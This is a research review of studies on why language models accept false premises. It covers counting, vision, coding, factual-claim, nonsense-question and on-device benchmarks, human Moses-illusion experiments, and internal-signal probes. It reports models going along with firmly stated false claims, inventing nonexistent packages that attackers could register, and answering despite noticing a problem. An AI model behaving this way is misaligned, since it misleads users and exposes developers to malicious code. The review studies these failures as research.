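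In the failure analysis of the reasoning runs, more than two thirds of the errors on presupposing questions about look-alikes involved an object that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. Wang, Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that resemblance alone doesn't cause the failures, which is right, but the accuracy figures already imply it. The five models made errors on 59.8% of the presupposing questions and 18.8% of the plain ones. Even if a model that got the plain question about an object wrong always got the presupposing one wrong too, 69% of the errors on presupposing questions would still involve objects that the model had correctly called absent.

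A judge model then read the reasoning traces in those cases and sorted the errors by cause. In the most common kind, the tested model treated the real object as evidence for the absent one. For the newspaper picture, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the object "looks like a newspaper or a large magazine" and then worked out the position of "the magazine" without reconsidering what it was. Less often, a model assumed that the object existed without citing anything in the picture. This fits the higher acceptance of look-alikes, since nothing in the picture is likely to be mistaken for an unrelated object.

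Wang, Cui and colleagues also measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) went to the real object in 50 pairs of questions. While the model wrote its answer, average attention per word fragment was 17% higher for the presupposing question than for the plain one. The measurements varied so widely that this difference is weak evidence on its own.

### Overstating the number of objects

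Counting allows a finer test because researchers can make the same claim a little more wrong each time. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* tested each of three models only on pictures whose objects that model had counted correctly. The researchers asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, for instance four waterlilies when there were three.

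When a picture contained two to four objects, the models accepted the wrong number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one, even though they had just shown they could count the objects. They usually gave the correct number when the overstatement was larger. We would expect this pattern if plausibility matters.

When a picture had more than four objects, the size of the error stopped mattering. Models repeated the wrong number in as many as 80% to 90% of cases, whether it was too high by one or by five. This is another ceiling effect, since a model that accepts nearly every number can't accept the believable ones much more often. Models even described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine, which shows that they can accept a wildly implausible claim.

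The models were less confident in their counts for the larger groups, even when the counts were correct. Two of the three models were moderately more likely to repeat the false number when they gave the correct one a lower probability (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46), but in the third the correlation was only 0.1. So the effect of plausibility may depend on how confident a model is in the fact that contradicts the premise.

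### When supplied data seem to support the premise

A false premise can also gain plausibility from a document in the model's context. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a short summary of data about a neighbourhood, including its population, buildings and shops. Perez then asked two ordinary questions, followed by a third with a false premise that the data contradicted. Perez tested 16 configurations of 11 models and ran each conversation ten times.

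Each answer scored 1 if it rejected the premise using the data, 0.5 if it hedged or corrected the premise without the data, and 0 if it accepted the premise. The table shows the total as a share of the maximum.

| Neighbourhood | False premise | What the data showed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Side, Chicago | Supermarkets are within an easy walk | No supermarkets | 65% |
| Central Paris | This is one of the city's calmer, lower-density corners | About 26,800 residents per square kilometre | 43% |
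| Old Quarter, Hanoi | Hardly anyone lives here, away from the shops | About 40,500 residents per square kilometre | 14% |

The Hanoi premise began with a true statement, that the Old Quarter is mainly commercial and touristic. The notes supplied with the data also warned that busy commercial areas can have low population figures. Many models treated this general warning as a fact about the Old Quarter and used it to support the user, although the data showed that the Old Quarter had the highest density of the three neighbourhoods.

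In the full results, models did worst where they could read the data as supporting the premise, but each city had a different question. A model can reject the Chicago premise by looking at a list of shops, whereas it has to interpret a density figure to reject the Hanoi premise. In Perez's own explanation, the refutation becomes less literal as the premise becomes more plausible. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. Qwen3-14B without reasoning scored 10 out of 10 in Chicago, 2 in Paris and 8.5 in Hanoi.

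Reasoning raised the total score of each of the two smallest Qwen3 models but lowered that of the largest, whose Hanoi score fell from 8.5 to 2. In Hanoi, the reasoning mostly elaborated on the misreading of the warning instead of correcting it.

Perez suggests testing premises at several levels of plausibility. A matched version could keep the Hanoi data and the question and remove only the warning about commercial areas. If models then rejected the premise more often, neither the city nor the difficulty of reading a density figure could explain the change.

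## Do larger, newer and reasoning models still accept plausible false premises?

Larger and newer models tend to reject more false premises, but they still accept many that look ordinary. Among the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested on KG-FPQ, the larger ones did not reliably do better. Other researchers have since tested newer and much larger models on impossible programming requests, false factual claims and nonsense questions. None of them graded the premises by plausibility, so their results are better evidence of how much models have improved than of what still misleads them.

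### Impossible programs and missing packages

A developer can ask for a program that nobody could write, or for one that uses a package nobody has published. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such requests by hand, in three families:

- Theoretical impossibilities conflict with a mathematical result or contradict themselves. One asks for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are.
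- Plausible nonexistent entities are packages, language features and settings that sound real. One request is to add the Rust package `serde_ultra`, which doesn't exist.
- The remaining family is a mixture of misspelled package names, packages requested in the wrong programming language, familiar problems with an unusual twist, and open tasks that name nothing false.

Ninety-one solvable requests served as controls, each a small edit of an impossible one, such as the same task with a real package. Seventeen open-weight models each answered every request once. A judge model labelled a response as a hallucination if it relied on something that doesn't exist or can't work. The judge's labels matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses.

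The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. On the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. They refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution can't explain the refusals.

The table shows hallucination rates by model size. The column for JavaScript and Rust packages covers 22 of the requests about plausible nonexistent entities.

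| Model size | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | JavaScript and Rust packages | Misspellings and other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

From the group of smallest models to the group of largest, the hallucination rate fell by 52 percentage points on theoretical impossibilities and by 27 on plausible nonexistent entities. The odds of hallucinating also fell more on theoretical impossibilities, by a factor of about 11 compared with about 5, whereas in some of the earlier comparisons odds ratios gave a different ranking. With only 17 models, the trend for nonexistent entities could be chance, since a correlation that strong would arise about 6% of the time if size made no difference.

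Models did worst on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where they hallucinated on 94% of requests for packages that don't exist. The rate was 87% for Rust packages, 63% for Python modules and 33% for Java. When asked for help with a nonexistent npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Fifteen of the other 16 models also made something up. Such answers are a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

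Some of these hallucinations would not count as acceptance on other benchmarks. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination even if the model warns that a package might not exist before writing code for it. These responses, which they call hedged compliance, made up 19% of hallucinations, or about 10% of all responses to impossible requests. Counting them as rejections would lower the models' acceptance rate from 54% to about 44%.

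Hedging made up 29% of hallucinations in the three models that hallucinated least, but only 4% in CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, which hallucinated most. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. The evidence is weak because the judge's labels for the type of hallucination matched human labels only 67% of the time.

### Size and age

The smallest models in the study are also the oldest. All four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer came out in 2023 or 2024, and all five with at least 80 billion came out in 2025 or 2026. Averaging the published scores by release year gives a trend about as steep as the one for size.

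| Release year | Models | Average hallucination rate on impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 78% |
| 2024 | 3 | 63% |
| 2025 | 7 | 57% |
| 2026 | 5 | 34% |

Models of almost the same size can hallucinate at very different rates. Five of the 17 models have 30 to 32 billion parameters, and their rates range from 29% for Gemma 4 to 68% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than 20 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 but hallucinated on 53% of requests.

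Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. Dasu and colleagues emphasise OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often than the smaller one on theoretical impossibilities (26% compared with 30%), but about as often on plausible nonexistent entities (80% compared with 79%). But in the same study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of requests, while the 32-billion-parameter version, also from 2024, did so on 37%. Size can therefore help a great deal within a family, though the published figures don't show how much of Qwen's improvement involved nonexistent packages.

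Dasu and colleagues ran the 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and ran the larger ones at full precision. Compression may have made the smaller models look worse. It would have favoured the larger model in the gpt-oss comparison, but that model still showed almost no improvement over the smaller one.

MiniMax-M3, a 2026 reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, was the main exception. It hallucinated on 31% of requests for plausible nonexistent entities and 50% of those for JavaScript and Rust packages, compared with 80% and 100% for the larger of the two gpt-oss models. On 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 solvable ones, it reasoned until it had used its whole allowance of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and gave no answer. It finished 23 of those 28 when given eight times the allowance.

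Long reasoning may explain why MiniMax-M3 did better with nonexistent packages, but its predecessor, MiniMax-M2.7, also ran out of tokens on some requests and still hallucinated on 51% of the impossible ones. The models also differ in size and training, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. In one response, even MiniMax-M3 described a nonexistent package for cleaning up untrusted web content as coming from Microsoft.

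### Does plausibility explain the missing packages?

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and go along with those that look ordinary, even when the task is impossible. They note that models hallucinated on 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages but on only 14% of those with a misspelled package name. This fits the idea that plausibility misleads models, but nobody rated how believable the requests were. The researchers chose the request families themselves and called one of them "plausible".

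The families also differ in how a model could detect the false premise. A model that knows the relevant theorem can work out that a program is impossible, even if the request sounds reasonable. Reasoning alone can't show that `serde_ultra` doesn't exist, because the model has to remember which packages exist or look the name up. It might have the same trouble with a nonexistent package whose name sounded ridiculous. Larger models could therefore improve more on theoretical impossibilities than on nonexistent packages because they reason better, even if plausibility has no effect.

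Misspelled package names don't fit the plausibility explanation if plausibility means closeness to the truth. A misspelling can differ from the real name by a single letter, yet models handled misspellings far better than invented names. The models had probably learned enough about the real packages to detect the misspellings.

The scoring also makes misspellings easier. A response that silently replaces a misspelled name with the correct one counts as correct, while one that silently replaces an invented name with a similar real package counts as a hallucination. But this scoring difference can't explain most of the gap, because 77% of the hallucinations about plausible nonexistent entities contained code that tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

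The individual request accounted for 34% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. Thirty-three of the 270 requests, including 10 of the 12 about npm packages, fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. But the 34% covers every difference between requests, including subject, programming language and wording, and may also include some chance variation. With 17 responses per request, the request would seem to account for about 6% of the variance even if all the requests were equally hard.

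Wording may have had a large effect on how often models hallucinated. Each request came in one of ten styles. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs" and on 43% of those in which the user said they were learning the language. No request appeared in more than one style, so some of this gap could come from other differences between the requests.

A better test of plausibility would change only the package name between requests. For example, every request could ask for help converting the same Rust data to JSON. Before any model saw the names, programmers with no access to the registry would rate how likely each package was to exist. Researchers would then compare how often models accepted invented names with high and low ratings.

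The test would also need real but obscure packages with similar ratings, because otherwise a model could score well by distrusting every unfamiliar name. The existing controls may not catch this, since they can use well-known packages. Someone would have to check the registry on the day of the test to make sure none of the fake names had become real. The test would need many more than 12 names per registry.

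Theoretical impossibilities would need a separate comparison between believable and unbelievable requests that violate the same theorem. If models hallucinated more on the believable requests, and also more on believable package names, then how easily they can work out the answer could not be the whole explanation.

### Reasoning and firmly stated claims

Reasoning made models worse at questions about absent look-alikes in PVFH-Bench, but it helped with false factual claims in the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues. They gathered about 13,000 claims that were true, false or, in a few cases, partly true. Most came from a game in which players wrote claims about Wikipedia articles to fool one another, and the rest concerned health and science. Each claim appeared in requests at all five levels of firmness.

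Six models from 2025 answered with reasoning on and off, except GPT-5 Mini, which answered with more and less reasoning. GPT-OSS 20B labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. It was also one of the tested models, but its labels closely matched those of a judge from another model family on a large subset of the responses.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, counting neutral responses as failures.

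The next table shows how often each model failed to challenge a false claim in its mildest and firmest wordings. For GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5 Mini, "with reasoning" means the medium setting.

| Model | Mildest, without reasoning | Mildest, with reasoning | Firmest, without reasoning | Firmest, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.3% | 21.2% | 84.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.3% | 20.0% | 63.5% | 44.8% |
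| Qwen3 32B | 26.8% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.8% | 20.8% | 45.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 15.3% | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.1% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 41.2% |

In five of the six models, reasoning made a bigger difference at the firmest wording than at the mildest. It reduced the effect of firm wording but didn't remove it. Firmness is separate from plausibility, so the table can't show whether reasoning also reduces the effect of plausibility.

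Without reasoning, the larger of the two Qwen3 models was more accurate on false claims (59.7%, compared with 54.7%). With reasoning, the smaller one was about as accurate (67.2%, compared with 66.3% for the larger). Part of the smaller model's gain may have come from rejecting more claims in general, because its accuracy on true claims fell by 7 points with reasoning on.

With reasoning, the models challenged 59% to 76% of the false claims from the Wikipedia game but only 33% to 54% of those about scientific findings. False scientific claims may be more believable, or the models may know less about the findings. The models may also tend to agree in general, since they agreed with 85% to 93% of the true scientific claims. Without plausibility ratings, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

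Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, and in 43% the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. As with hedged compliance in the code benchmark, a model could express doubt and still give the user what they asked for.

Reasoning also didn't consistently protect models against impossible programming requests. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which reasons before answering, hallucinated on 68% of them, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size that doesn't reason.

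### Nonsense questions and recent closed models

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench includes closed models from early 2026. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, all of which combine real terms so that they look legitimate. One legal question is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, which isn't a standard legal concept.

Arena, a website that compares AI models, has published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Three judge models label each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time. A response counts as clear pushback only if the model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it. The table shows the rate of clear pushback for selected models.

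| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Newer models did better in all three cases, though not every new version improved on the last. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48%, higher than its successor, but on 100 questions chance could produce a difference of 11 points. The trade publication The Stack reports in *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* that before the third quarter of 2025 every model on the benchmark accepted nonsense at least half the time.

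Arena found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones generally did better, but with big exceptions. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion by Arena's count, scored 13%. DeepSeek V3.2 also did poorly for its size on the code benchmark. In both tests, a developer's training methods seem to matter at least as much as the model's size.

Subtracting these scores from 100% would overstate acceptance, because the remainder includes responses that partly recognised the nonsense. Even in some responses given the lowest score, for accepting the nonsense, the model noticed the problem. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, analyses 8,000 responses. Its keyword search found that about 6% of those with the lowest score explicitly recognised the nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary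 intensity" isn't a standard legal term, then built a scoring system for it.

Whether that response should count as a failure depends on what the benchmark is for. It shows some recognition of the problem but still gives the user a way to score a made-up quantity. Giving partial credit to that 6% would hardly affect the comparison between developers, because it would raise the average for OpenAI's models by 0.013 and the average for Anthropic's by 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 2.

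One of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the highest-scoring model. Ashita Orbis found that this judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, so favouritism by the Claude judge doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. The GPT-5.2 judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other judges did. All 100 questions are nonsense, so the benchmark can't show whether high-scoring models also challenge sensible questions that merely sound odd.

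Ashita Orbis compared 25 models with different amounts of reasoning on BullshitBench. More reasoning raised the scores of 8 models, lowered the scores of 11 and made little difference to the other 6. Arena suggests that models learn to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use extra reasoning to construct an answer. Ashita Orbis suggests that reasoning often makes responses longer, which can make an objection less prominent and lower the score. The correlation between changes in length and changes in score was −0.38, so changes in length account for only about a seventh of the variation in score changes.

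In one example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning rejected a legal question's premise and received full marks. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", answered it using ideas from psychology and scored zero. The zero seems fair because the praise would give a user more confidence in a question that makes no sense, but Ashita Orbis treats the answer as deeper understanding that the scoring failed to reward.

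The questions use 13 techniques for creating nonsense, including "plausible nonexistent frameworks", "misapplied mechanisms", "nested nonsense" and "specificity traps", according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, an online listing. Like FalseQA's error types, the techniques have no natural order and could each produce both obvious and subtle nonsense, so they can't serve as plausibility levels. Arena's interactive viewer breaks the results down by technique, but with only 100 questions, each technique has fewer than 8 on average, so a single question could change a model's score on a technique by 13 points or more.

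BullshitBench's questions all look legitimate, so it lacks the obviously absurd ones needed for comparison. A low score shows that a model often goes along with plausible nonsense, but the model might go along with obvious nonsense just as often.

No published study appears to have tested the models released since mid-2026 on false premises graded by plausibility, so it is unknown how much plausibility affects whether the newest models accept a false premise.

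### A small model built into a device

Phones and laptops often run much smaller models than the ones at the top of these rankings. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. They asked it 150 ordinary questions and 110 with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist.

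Apple's model confidently answered 69% of the false-premise questions and either declined or challenged the rest. It refused only 0.7% of the ordinary questions. Three other models of similar size confidently answered far fewer of the same false-premise questions: 26% for Gemma-3-4B, 13% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Ministral-3B. So small size alone doesn't determine how often a model accepts false premises.

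The comparison has two weaknesses. Apple's model had to fit its answers into a fixed structure, which may have left less room for objections, while the other three ran on a hosted service. Pandey and colleagues also counted an answer as confident only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model gave an average rating of almost 99 on factual questions, but if another model accepted a false premise with a rating of 70, that answer would not be counted. The gap in overall acceptance may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

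Pandey and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by asking each question five times and withholding the answer when the responses disagreed too much. On 76 of the false-premise questions, confident answers fell from 75% to 3%. But only 28% of ordinary factual questions got an answer under the same method, and a user who gets no answer doesn't learn that the premise is false.

The method works when a model invents a different answer each time. A believable premise might lead it to the same wrong answer in all five attempts, and the check would then fail to flag that answer. Pandey and colleagues didn't grade their premises by plausibility, so their results can't show whether the method works equally well on believable and absurd ones.

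## Why would a model accept a premise it has the knowledge to reject?

People also accept premises they know to be false. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", even though many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and have tested several explanations for it, which could also apply to language models.

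### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981, in experiments that Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) summarise in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Participants were warned that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still answered 52.3% of the false-premise questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they had the knowledge to correct them.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the question into a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark", and asked whether it was true. Acceptance fell to 26.5%. The statement put Moses at the start of the sentence, and the task asked about the claim directly, so either change could have contributed to the drop. KG-FPQ shows a similar gap between its open and yes/no formats.

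In a third experiment, they changed only the name. People fell for the illusion more often when the name was closer in meaning to Noah, and "Nixon" eliminated it. KG-FPQ has a very similar design, in which only the substitute changes. Later researchers confirmed the effect of meaning and found that similar sound also strengthens the illusion, such as when the two names share the same number of syllables and the same first vowel. KG-FPQ's levels don't account for sound.

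Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people accept false premises out of politeness or lack of effort. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which had a false premise. Every question included the option "can't say", which the instructions said to choose if the question was unanswerable. The students chose it for 39% of the false-premise questions, but for 49% they chose the answer that accepted the premise. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, because they could object by simply choosing "can't say". In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced this error, known as the Moses illusion, only slightly.

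Missing knowledge can't explain all of the 49% either. Other students, asked directly for the correct names ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"), answered correctly 69.7% of the time. Even if students in the main experiment had accepted every premise they didn't know enough to correct, that would account for only about 30 of the 49 percentage points.

Reder and Kusbit had tested in another way whether people notice the error but politely overlook it. They told some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small errors. If politeness were the explanation, answering literally should have been easier, because it removes the step of overlooking the error. But participants were faster and more accurate when they could ignore errors, which suggests that noticing the error is the hard part.

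### Prior beliefs about a claim

Someone who answers the Moses question may know the fact that contradicts its premise, but listeners often have no such fact and can judge a presupposition only by how likely it seems. In *Prior Beliefs Modulate Projection*, Degen and Tonhauser (2021) studied this with 20 claims about strangers, such as "Julian dances salsa."

Participants rated how likely each claim was, such as "Julian dances salsa", after learning one fact about the person. Some learned that Julian is Cuban, and others that he is German. Participants also imagined overhearing a question that mentioned the claim, such as "Does Sam know that Julian dances salsa?", and rated how certain the speaker was that the claim was true. Both ratings ran from 0 to 1.

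In data from 286 participants, the more favourable fact raised the likelihood rating by 0.45 and the certainty rating by 0.14. The result held when separate groups gave the two ratings. A participant's own likelihood rating also predicted the certainty rating better than the group's average did.

So people treat a plausible claim as more firmly presupposed than an implausible one, even when the wording is the same. But the experiment measured how committed the speaker seemed, and a listener can think a speaker is certain but wrong. The effect may also depend on the words that introduce the claim. An earlier study by Lorson found no effect for "stop" in questions such as whether James or Linda had stopped working as a plumber.

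### Moses questions for language models

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave Moses-style questions to an early version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. In a question about which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white dog, they replaced "dog" with a close substitute ("cat") or a more distant one ("mouse"). They ran each question 1,000 times and told the models to answer it, or to say "wrong" if they detected an error.

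ChatGPT flagged 13% of the close substitutes and 17% of the distant ones. Cai and colleagues describe this as a humanlike illusion, but the difference is small. It was no longer statistically significant when they removed questions that the original human study had printed as examples, which ChatGPT might have seen in training. Vicuna accepted nearly everything, flagging about 2% of both kinds.

The low overall rates are more informative than the four-point gap. ChatGPT had explicit permission to object and still missed more than 80% of the errors, so reluctance to contradict the user is a poor explanation for its failures. Similarly, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* found in 2022 that GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false premise in 72% of test questions. One of the questions placed Barcelona's Sagrada Família in Madrid. Both tests used models that are now very old.

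### Three explanations and their predictions

The human experiments suggest three reasons why a model might accept a false premise. It might compare the premise too loosely with what it knows, so that a nearly correct premise passes (partial matching). It might lack the knowledge to tell close alternatives apart (missing knowledge). Or it might notice the error and answer anyway (cooperative answering).

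| Explanation | Prediction for facts the model knows | What should restore rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Partial matching | It accepts close substitutes more often than distant ones | Drawing attention to the premise |
| Missing knowledge | It rejects close and distant substitutes equally well | Supplying the missing fact |
| Cooperative answering | It accepts close substitutes more often only if it excuses small errors more readily | Permission to object |

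When a test mixes known and unknown facts, all three explanations are consistent with a model accepting Liverpool more often than the *Mona Lisa*. Ignorance alone can produce that pattern, and so can cooperation, if the model treats Liverpool as a slip but objects to a painting. The order of KG-FPQ's levels therefore can't show which explanation is right.

### How much is missing knowledge?

KG-FPQ's check on true premises can't always show that a model has the knowledge to reject the false version, even when the model has no bias towards "yes". Someone who knows that Lennon died in New York can rule out Liverpool, because people die in only one place. But knowing that Leonardo DiCaprio appears in *Titanic* doesn't rule out that James Cameron does too, because a film has many cast members.

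Splitting KG-FPQ's results by relation would show how much this matters. If missing knowledge causes most of the difference between levels, the difference should be much smaller for relations with one answer, such as place of death, than for relations with many. As a stricter check, researchers could ask "Where did John Lennon die?" several times, keep only the facts that a model gets right every time, and test those facts at all six levels.

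In both PVFH-Bench and the counting experiment, models often accepted premises that they could contradict when asked directly, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a general test for whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. They repeat a question with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, a term they illustrate with the Moses question. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty, they put the case in a separate category.

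This test requires only weak evidence of knowledge. For the errors that Kim and colleagues classified as semantic illusions, the median share of correct answers across 30 paraphrases was only 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time, independently, has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 tries. Yes/no questions would make the problem far worse, because a guess is right about half the time.

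Kim and colleagues also found that methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This fits their distinction, but an error that sometimes disappears by itself should be easier to correct whatever its cause. They studied wrong answers in general rather than false premises, so applying the test to KG-FPQ would need a stricter rule, such as requiring correct answers to most of the paraphrases.

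### Facts that a model states only when asked

Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, often fails to correct a falsehood that it would correct if asked about that fact directly. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested it on 25 facts, using five ways of introducing the same falsehood. One way was to presuppose the falsehood, as in a prompt that asks how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. Minerva failed to correct 18 of the 25 falsehoods presented this way. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, for example after citing an invented source or a supposed consensus, the model got only one to four of the 25 wrong.

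The paper says in one place that the question is identical in all five prompts, but elsewhere that the presupposing version asks about something else. The London example supports the second description, because "Paris" answers a question about the capital of France but not one about the number of inhabitants. The experiment therefore shows that Minerva can state the fact when the question calls for it, but it doesn't show that presupposition alone causes the failure. A fairer comparison would assert that London is the capital of France and then ask how many people live there.

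Davide and Collovà also looked for the correct answer inside the model, using a lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into a ranking of the words it might produce. The correct name was among the top ten words in at least one of the later layers in 25 of the 29 errors across all five kinds of prompt, including all 18 errors on prompts that presupposed a falsehood.

This is evidence against missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that Minerva detected the mistake. The words "capital of France" could trigger "Paris" without any comparison between Paris and London. That would fit partial matching, just as people may have Noah's name in memory and never compare it with Moses. Cooperative answering also requires the model to detect a conflict.

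The researchers then removed the internal signal for the false name while the model wrote its response. This corrected 11 of the 25 errors and made three responses worse, according to human annotators who didn't know which treatment each response had received. Removing a random signal of the same size corrected none. The false name in the prompt may therefore have kept the model from giving the correct one.

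Davide and Collovà found a more direct sign of detection when they trained a simple classifier on Minerva's internal activity. On facts outside its training set, the classifier distinguished false premises from true ones with up to 77% accuracy. Removing the signal it used didn't correct any of the 25 errors, and they conclude that information can be readable inside a model without controlling what the model writes. But removing the signal is a weak test of whether Minerva uses it. If the signal acts as a warning that the premise is false, removing it should make a correction less likely. Strengthening the signal would be a better test.

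### Do models detect the error and stay silent?

A model must detect a false premise to answer cooperatively, so the detection should leave some trace inside the model. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) looked for such a trace in five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

Wagner reports a measure called AUROC. If each question gets a score for how sound it seems, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound question scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the scores separate the two kinds perfectly.

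The table compares results on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, with those on CREPE. The ranges cover the five models.

| Source of the score | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Only the words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |

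Much of the near-perfect score on SelfAware could reflect the topic of the questions rather than an ability to detect bad ones. A program that uses only the question's words scores 0.87, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects than the answerable ones. CREPE makes this shortcut harder because all its questions come from the same Reddit forum, and the internal signal is much weaker on CREPE.

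Even so, the internal signal on CREPE is better than the models' self-reports. When asked directly whether a question contained a false assumption, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67, and the fifth, which labelled nearly every question sound, scored 0.43. A model's confidence was almost useless, so a fluent, confident answer is little evidence that the premise is true.

Wagner also tested the effect of instructing a model to point out any false assumption. Llama-3.1-8B answered 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false presuppositions, according to a strict automatic check that could miss indirect corrections. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the questions with false presuppositions, but also 57% of those without. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups, challenging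 76% of the questions with false presuppositions and 78% of those without.

The instruction made these models challenge everything more often. If they had recognised the errors and left them uncorrected out of politeness, it should have led them to challenge mainly the false presuppositions. Cooperative answering therefore can't explain most of their failures on CREPE, although larger models might behave differently. Missing knowledge is a plausible alternative explanation, since many of CREPE's questions contain misconceptions that even people with web access had trouble spotting.

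The internal signal was still useful. When Wagner gave Llama the instruction only for the 35% of questions the signal marked as most suspicious, Llama challenged 42% of the false presuppositions and 14% of the sound questions. At CREPE's natural rate of false presuppositions (26%), roughly half of Llama's challenges would be justified, compared with 31% when it always received the instruction. A justified challenge can contain a wrong correction, and only 53% of the explicit ones passed an automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections.

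Models sometimes notice a problem and carry on, as in the hedged compliance that *Refusing the Impossible* describes. Nobody has measured how often this kind of cooperative answering explains why models accept KG-FPQ's premises.

Applying Wagner's method to KG-FPQ's six levels would help separate the explanations. If partial matching is the cause, the internal signal should be weaker for Liverpool than for the *Mona Lisa*, even when the model can reliably answer where Lennon died. Under cooperative answering, the signal should be strong for both, but the model would be more likely to answer without correcting Liverpool. Researchers would need to train the classifier on other facts and check that it wasn't just detecting the awkward grammar of some substitutions.

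### Does checking the premise first help?

A model that can't tell sound premises from false ones may need a relevant fact as well as an instruction to check. Qin and colleagues, who reused KG-FPQ's yes/no questions about art, designed a method that verifies the premise before the model answers:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question as a short logical statement, such as "Nominated (film, award)".
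2. A search program looks for the most relevant facts in a knowledge graph.
3. A language model compares the statement with those facts and decides whether the premise is false.
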